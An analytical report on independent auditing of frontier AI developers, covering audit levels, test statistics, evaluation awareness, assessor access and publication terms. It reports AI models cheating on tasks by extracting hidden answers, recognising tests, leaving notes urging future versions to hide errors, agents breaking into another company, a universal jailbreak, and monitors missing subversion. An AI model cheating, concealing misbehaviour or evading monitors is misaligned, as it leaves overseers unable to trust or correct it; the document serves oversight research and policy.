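An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, so they can also catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is meant to expose even fairly small hidden runs by a well-funded cheat. The AAL proposal calls this level "treaty-grade" and says it may eventually be necessary for checking an agreement between the United States and China.

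In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which assessors had already tried in early pilots, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain, and their cost estimates are also very loose.

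An AAL-1 audit, the recommended minimum, offers little to a rival that suspects a company of lying. A careless company could pass one by making false statements that the auditor can't check. The rival would still learn something about the one system that the auditor tested, but not whether the company takes the same care with its other systems. Some professions would not call such a limited review an audit.

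### How long a finding lasts

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. The developer may later relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool or change the instructions it receives with every request. Any of these changes could make the system more dangerous, even if the model itself stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

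One proposal is for auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes, rather than give all findings the same expiry date. Auditors might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review a training run, release or serious incident when it happens. Automated monitors would track the public system's behaviour continuously.

Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, and lapse when one of them changes. For instance, an auditor might certify Example AI's model for use with version 4 of its hacking filter and without internet access. If the company gives the model internet access twelve days later, the certificate lapses that day, even if the auditor had expected it to last a year. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, because a developer may alter its system many times a month and auditors have not agreed on how large a change should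 trigger a new review.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *f* of the requests it receives, and an assessor tests it on requests chosen at random. It passes any one test with probability 1 − *f*. If the tests are independent, it passes all *m* of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If a model fails on 1 per cent of requests, an assessor who runs 300 tests has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, because the chance that the model passes them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

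Rearranging the formula shows that a desired chance of detection *c* requires *m* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*) tests, where ln is the natural logarithm. When *f* is small and *c* is 95 per cent, *m* is about 3 divided by *f*, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find.

| Share of requests that cause a failure | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
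|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Passing every test does not show that a model never fails. A model that fails on 1 request in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of passing all of 300 tests, but if it answers ten million requests a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day. A careful developer would therefore claim only what its tests support. After 3,000 tests on randomly chosen requests with no failures, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000.

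The same arithmetic applies to tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, so AISI could easily have missed the ability. AISI also found that results kept improving as it let the model process more text per attempt, up to the highest limit it tried. Failure in a limited number of attempts, or with a limited amount of text, is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something.

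AISI has released optstop, a tool that helps assessors test more efficiently by continuing where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. Even with this tool, a few hundred random tests will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million requests.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that the assessor notices every failure. If 300 requests are really ten requests in 30 different wordings, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of requests would then be about 10 per cent. If the tests are independent but the assessor overlooks half the failures, the chance falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

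### When the model recognises a test

Test results are misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests and behaves well in all of those, the assessor will, on average, miss half the failures. Running twice as many tests can make up for this. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well each time, the assessor won't find a failure however many tests they run.

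Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this problem in GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, in 22.1 per cent of samples the model's writing showed at least moderate suspicion that its alignment was being tested, compared with 17.3 and 11.7 per cent for early versions of two previous models. These figures include only suspicions that the models put into words, so the true rates could be higher.

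In one test, Apollo checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding ability, by giving the model a reason to score below 50 per cent. The model scored 99.6 per cent, apparently an honest result. But 52 per cent of the samples showed at least moderate suspicion of a test, and some described the exercise as a "sandbagging/deception eval". The comparison samples, which gave the model no incentive to underperform, showed no such suspicion. Apollo could not tell from the score alone whether the model would have been as honest if it had suspected nothing.

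### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a result impossible to interpret even when the assessor catches it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI provided access to the model and its raw chains of thought, and answered a questionnaire, so the evaluation was close to AAL-1.

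GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- With cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.
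- With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

The estimates disagree mainly because they use different scoring rules, so repeating the same tasks would not resolve the disagreement. The best rule depends on the claim. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what the model could do at its best should not, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly.

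METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable the full automation of AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence for it came from the company being assessed. METR cautioned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

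### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

Test results are also of limited use if the developer releases a different version from the one the assessor tested. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping hackers. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

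OpenAI reported in the system card that other outside testers had attacked the safeguards, and that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and verified. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but it does not show how long a fresh team of experts would need to find a new one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. It did not claim that the model was dangerous, and it acknowledged that OpenAI could also catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

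AISI's jailbreak also shows why the sampling formula is a poor guide to security. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so an assessor could test thousands of ordinary requests without finding a jailbreak that experts can build in an afternoon. A more useful claim would be that a team of stated skill attacked the released version for a stated time without success. The team would need proof that it had the released version, and AAL-2 auditors are supposed to obtain that proof.

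### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

Some claims would remain open even with better tests of the right version. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, does not show early signs of escaping control, and can't help cause a catastrophe. Behavioural tests show only what a model does during testing, so they can't distinguish a model that hides an objective throughout its tests from one that has no such objective.

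Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for many other claims. Completing a hacking task shows that a model can do it, and tests can also establish limits on bias. They call assurance "fragile" when independent assessors can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from the result, though the claim may still be true.

The argument is sound for a model that conceals its aims perfectly, but weaker for one that sometimes reveals them. If a deceptive model reveals its aims in 1 test in 100, then 300 independent tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, so a clean record is some evidence of honesty. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it added that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.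 A clean record will therefore be weaker evidence of honesty as models get better at concealment.

The claim that governments demand such proof is less well supported. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other policies, comparing the access that their evidence seems to require with the access that outside assessors usually have. They checked only four against the original legal text, and acknowledged that the ratings involve judgement. They distinguish between satisfying a law and verifying a claim, since a company may be able to comply just by submitting documents. Their survey is stronger evidence that outsiders could not confirm these claims than that the law requires anyone to confirm them.

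One proposed remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. An assessor could train a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. The assessor could then alter parts of that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check whether the pattern first appeared during safety training. An independent body would set the minimum scores in advance, and the assessor would publish the result even if the checks failed.

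Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would flag at least 95 of them, along with 999 honest responses, so only about 1 in 11 flagged responses would be deceptive. A flag would therefore help an assessor decide which responses to examine, but it would not prove deception.

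A probe can also give consistent results without measuring what matters, and a developer could train a model to pass it. Seth and Sankarapu consider the first problem the strongest objection to their proposal. They hope that several independent kinds of internal evidence will be harder to fool than one. Their full set of checks is not yet practical on the largest models. They would reconsider their position if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence proved no better at telling well-behaved models from deceptive ones.

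Some researchers would rather limit the harm a model can do, whatever its aims. Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often require answers about the model itself, which this approach does not provide. But a developer that writes its own commitments can choose what to claim. Example AI, for instance, could claim that its monitors caught at least 290 of 300 staged attempts to steal the model's weights, rather than that the model has no hidden objectives. An assessor could check this claim by watching the exercise, although the result would provide little evidence about kinds of theft that nobody had thought to stage.

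## Giving outside assessors access and the right to publish

An outside assessor can observe whether a company's monitors detect staged thefts only if the company grants access. A contract between them usually sets what the assessor may examine and how much of it can be made public.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the contracts the company was using with outside assessors that year. An assessor could publish research on a model only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. Confidential information included the assessor's own results and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor might need permission even to describe the limits on their work. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it pointed to reports by METR and Apollo Research published after such a review.

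In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges about embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. These pledges made the contract more important, because the company has more to lose if such an assessor talks about what they have seen.

### The terms to settle

The contract should settle scope first, because a right to publish is little use to an assessor who could study only one harmless model. It should name the models, the period and the questions, and state whether the assessor may follow a lead beyond them. Suppose an assessor at Example AI is studying a coding model and finds a log in which a different, unreleased model tampered with a test. Under a narrow contract, the assessor would need the company's permission to investigate it. METR set a wider scope for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed how each company used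 AI agents internally instead of judging one model at a time.

The two sides then need to list the systems and records that the assessor can open. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it worked mainly from documents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it received a version of the report with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had to think of those questions itself, whereas an assessor with an employee's account can search the company's files and may find a document that nobody thought to mention.

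The contract should set separate rules for conversations with staff, covering who picks the interviewees, whether a manager may sit in, whether employees may approach the assessor unprompted, and whether the assessor may publish what they hear. An engineer who knows that a team skipped a test is unlikely to say so in front of the manager who told them to skip it.

Time and headcount determine how much of this access an assessor can use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They first had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability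 than human researchers". Three people on site for six days have 18 working days in total, compared with roughly 500 for a team of six that stays for four months.

A developer may approve an assessor's text before publication, as OpenAI did in 2025, or only see it in advance. METR sent the four companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

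A developer without editorial control over a report may still be able to redact facts from it. A redaction rule should list the kinds of information the developer may remove and set a deadline for removing it. It should also let the assessor disclose that something is missing and explain how much it matters. Otherwise, readers may mistake a report missing its most important paragraph for a complete one.

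The parties will sometimes disagree about whether a fact belongs in one of the protected categories. They can agree that the assessor may object in public, or appoint a referee in advance to read the disputed passage and decide. A referee would be the stronger remedy, because readers who hear only that the two sides disagree cannot tell which is right.

Finally, assessors need protection from retaliation. A developer that dislikes a finding could sue, cut off funding or refuse future access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still needs companies to let it in. The wish to be invited back influenced its judgement in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and that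 it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions and does not report that anyone threatened it.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions that embedded assessments should meet to be credible:

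1. **Independence.** Assessors keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
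3. **Transparency.** Assessors publish their methods, findings and evidence, and disclose what access they had and on what terms. They can also speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish assessors for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even after a bad report.
5. **Access.** Assessors get what the company's own highly privileged employees get, including the same systems, data, tools and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

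In the fifth condition, the signatories compare an assessor's access with that of senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments. This is more precise than "employee-level access", which could mean the access of a junior employee in sales. An outsider could check this by asking the company which systems those senior employees can open, then asking the assessor whether they can open the same ones.

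Under the third condition, redactions must end after a fixed time and may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. These categories are still broad, and the letter does not specify who decides when an interest is critical, so a company could honour the condition and withhold a great deal as intellectual property.

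Some signatories work for organisations that the companies might admit as assessors, including the head of the research lab Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. They know what problems earlier assessments had, but they also stand to benefit from wide access. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less at stake. All signed in a personal capacity. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

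The letter is not binding, but its signatories want companies and lawmakers to standardise and enforce conditions like these, and they offer a standard called AEF-1 as an example. AEF-1 defines terms that an assessor and a company can adopt for a particular evaluation, so that they don't have to write their own and readers have something to compare the result with. The AI Evaluator Forum links to three early adopters: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and the principles of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Adopting the standard evidently does not guarantee everything in the letter, since METR let companies drop out of its exercise without telling the public.

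### Four arrangements compared

Assessors and developers tried four arrangements in 2026. In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That summer, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms. In October, Anthropic let in six METR employees on terms reported by NDTV. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last column of the table describes Apollo's agreement because Apollo published its terms in some detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length.

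| | *Frontier Risk Report* | METR–Redwood pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risk that AI agents inside four companies start running without permission | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about whether models work against their developers |
| **Systems and records** | The most capable internal models, their chains of thought, and information the companies supplied | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can open, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Relevant code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of agreed models |
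| **Staff** | Company staff worked with METR on the process | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Authorised staff chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names |
| **People and time** | Assessment period of 16 February to 16 March | One researcher from each group, 21 July to 11 August | Six METR employees | Six Apollo researchers for four months |
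| **Publication** | METR wrote the report without needing approval, but a company could withdraw silently beforehand | A broad summary for the public, and 61 pages for OpenAI | No approval needed | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| **Redaction** | Companies could remove any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the fact highly relevant | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions | Narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |

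In the first two arrangements, METR could have more access or more freedom to publish, but not both. It controlled the text of the *Frontier Risk Report* but relied on what the companies chose to give it. In the pilot, it worked inside OpenAI's infrastructure, under escort and on company devices that stayed in the building, but could publish only a summary. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its live safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

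The terms also let a company hide a damaging private report by leaving silently. If five companies had joined the exercise and one had left after seeing such a report, the public would have read about four companies and never known about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened. METR accepted the terms to get a first exercise under way, and described the pilot as not "designed to provide robust accountability".

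METR's agreement with Anthropic offers deep access and freedom to publish, but the company's other assessors get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of assessor. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and in October 2026 METR was the only organisation in it. SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after that review. Readers therefore can't judge how much access or freedom to publish an "independent evaluator" of Anthropic had without knowing its tier.

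OpenAI's agreements vary too. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and within that run it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). Transluce will examine whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training are sufficient, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide on a release. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. The commentator Mowshowitz, who also writes as thezvi, thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may well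 make the models safer, but it will give a rival or regulator less of a check on OpenAI than the other three will.

### From the September pledges to the contracts

In his pledge of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that assessors should have "employee-like access" and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" but that companies should be allowed to protect sensitive information.

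The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It had told familiar assessors that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full texts. It said that redacting confidential information was its standard practice and that assessors could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

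One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

Anthropic's agreement comes close to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access "broadly comparable" to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They don't need approval to publish. Anthropic also asks its staff to treat them like colleagues who work on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.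 But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, while METR's access depends only on Anthropic's promise.

OpenAI's agreements are further from Altman's pledge. The company announced that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in late September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they did not meet the pledge.

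Neither pledge was precise enough to settle the matter completely. "Employee-like" doesn't specify which employee, and many employees of a large company can't open the training data either, so OpenAI could have argued that its assessors see more than most of its staff. But an ordinary employee can discuss work with a colleague without the company's permission, while Apollo's researchers need permission to discuss theirs with anyone OpenAI has not approved. On that point, the agreement falls short of any natural reading of the pledge.

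### The objections to OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to raise a concern without their manager finding out has little reason to contact Apollo.

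According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. These messages would be useful because staff didn't write them for assessors. If a team writes in a safety document for an assessor that it considered a warning carefully, the messages from that week could show whether anyone had discussed it.

Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it had set different terms for each organisation. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the restrictions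 it lists come mostly from what OpenAI and the assessors published.

The sharpest criticism came from Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. He had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

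OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm in a statement something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

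This reply answers part of the criticism. Letting assessors ask to meet other employees is better than limiting them to a fixed list, provided that OpenAI usually agrees, and Apollo could publish how many requests the company refused. It is also reasonable for a first phase to start small. But the lack of a formal standard doesn't explain the limits very well, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already accepted broader terms with one of the same assessors. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo believes a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, including every relevant record, in case a developer tries to hide something unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

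Anthropic's more generous terms drew a different objection, that the assessment team was too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. In the same article John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both may be right. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, and their work is useful as long as their report makes clear which questions they never reached.

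### What Apollo's four claims can establish

OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims for Apollo to assess. All four concern subversion, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on itself or later models. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

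The first claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert. Apollo can examine the training data, the rewards and the model's reasoning in past runs, but only for the models and periods the agreement covers. If OpenAI carried out ten training runs and the agreement covers three, a clean result is evidence about the other seven only if OpenAI trained them in much the same way.

Apollo will also assess whether strong tests bring out any subversion. The result depends on how hard the testers try and whether the model realises it is being tested. Apollo's access to intermediate versions helps because a tendency to subvert may be visible early in training and better hidden later.

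The third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is the hardest to support with OpenAI's records alone. Apollo will see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Given the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, the monitors could have missed an attempt, so a lack of flags doesn't show that none happened. Apollo could partly make up for this by searching the underlying logs itself, if the agreement lets it see enough of them.

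The fourth claim is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The other conclusions depend heavily on it. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, Apollo's searches through its reasoning would find nothing whether or not the model had such plans. Apollo plans to report on training incentives first and on the other three claims in a second report, so readers of the first won't yet know how far to trust evidence taken from the models' reasoning.

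If Apollo confirms all four claims, a fair headline would be "Assessors found no sign of subversion in two OpenAI models between January and March". "Assessors find OpenAI's models safe" would be wrong, because Apollo would not have studied whether criminals could misuse the models, whether a thief could steal their weights, or whether OpenAI delays a release when its tests go badly. A rival worried specifically about subversion would still find the narrower headline useful.

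The rule on conversations narrows the reports further. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a signed statement that the fact is true). For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't report that the monitor was off, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

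This rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company, but it also gives OpenAI an incentive to keep incomplete records. The Forum's conditions would let an assessor publish such a fact unless it fell into a protected category, and the assessor could describe it as one employee's account.

### When a fact about risk is also a trade secret

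Much of the argument over publication arises because the facts that best show how dangerous a model is can also be those a competitor would most like to know.

Training data is one example. A developer may report that its model never resists being shut down. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, has explained that an assessor has to see the training data to tell whether the model generally behaves this way or was trained for the test. But a developer's choice of training data is part of what makes its model better than a rival's.

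A model's architecture, or internal design, can raise the same problem. Suppose Example AI changes its model's architecture so that the model does half of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. This makes the model faster, and Example AI wants to keep the method from its rivals. Monitors that read the written reasoning would now miss half of the model's reasoning, and an assessor who could not mention the change would be unable to explain why the monitors had become less reliable. Anthropic's agreement with METR keeps architectural details off limits, so such a conflict could arise there despite METR's broad access.

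The companies fear that embedded assessors could carry secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express. Assessors can also become targets, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is attractive to attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed that they had not reached any sensitive information.

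The two sides have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring assessors from working inside two companies at once. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks but somewhat weaken the assessment. Staff may speak less freely in front of an observer. The ban would leave fewer of the already scarce experts available, and make it harder to notice when one company neglects a precaution that another takes.

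A developer can also influence a report without changing its conclusions. When OpenAI prepared the final report on the Hugging Face attack, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Reuters. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same. But a finding that moves from the first page to the twentieth will reach fewer readers, and a list of redactions would not show the move. An assessor can avoid this by keeping control of the text and letting the company mark only the words it wants removed.

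Good redaction rules can show readers where the conflict affected the result, though they can't remove it. An assessor's report on Example AI might include this note in place of the missing passage: "We removed two paragraphs about model architecture at the company's request. We needed them to judge whether monitoring works. Readers who cannot see them should treat our conclusion as moderately well supported." The company keeps its secret, and a rival can decide how much weight to give the rest of the report. The assessor could give the full version to the company's board, as the Forum recommends, so that at least some people with authority over the managers read it.

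Apollo's agreement allows something close to this, because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. METR can do the same at Anthropic, and can also say if it considers a redaction unjustified. Under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, neither could publish such a note without the company's consent.

### What embedded assessors have published

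By late November 2026, assessors had published results from a few short visits. METR reported on its test of Anthropic's monitoring in March, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack came out in August, and the summary of the OpenAI pilot followed on 22 October. All of this work began before the September pledges.

On 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report described as the work of its six-person team at Anthropic. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but labelled both as external reviews. It has promised that its report on Anthropic will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work.

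OpenAI's four assessors had just signed their agreements. Apollo did not announce a starting date, but even if its researchers began on 16 November, the day of the announcement, their four months would last until mid-March 2027.

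## Keeping assessors independent of the companies they assess

Even an assessor with full access and the right to publish may soften its criticism of a company whose goodwill it needs. Redaction rules can't prevent this, because the assessor does so before the company sees a draft. Anyone who relies on the report therefore needs to know who chose the assessor, who paid for the work, and what the assessor stood to lose by criticising the company.

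### How an assessor loses independence

In most markets for outside audits, the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

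A company may also buy other services from its assessor, and may pay more for them than for the assessment. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Enron, an American energy company whose collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, they write, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client.

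An assessor that takes no money from a company still needs the company to give it access, and METR's wish to be invited back affected its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Assessors can have a conflict of interest if they used to work for an AI developer or hope to work for one. Many people with the skills to assess a frontier developer have worked for one, and they may own shares they can't sell for years. A former Example AI engineer with $500,000 in company shares could lose money by publishing a damaging finding about the company. An assessor who hopes to work there next year also has a reason to be lenient. In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between the companies and auditing, in either direction.

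### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

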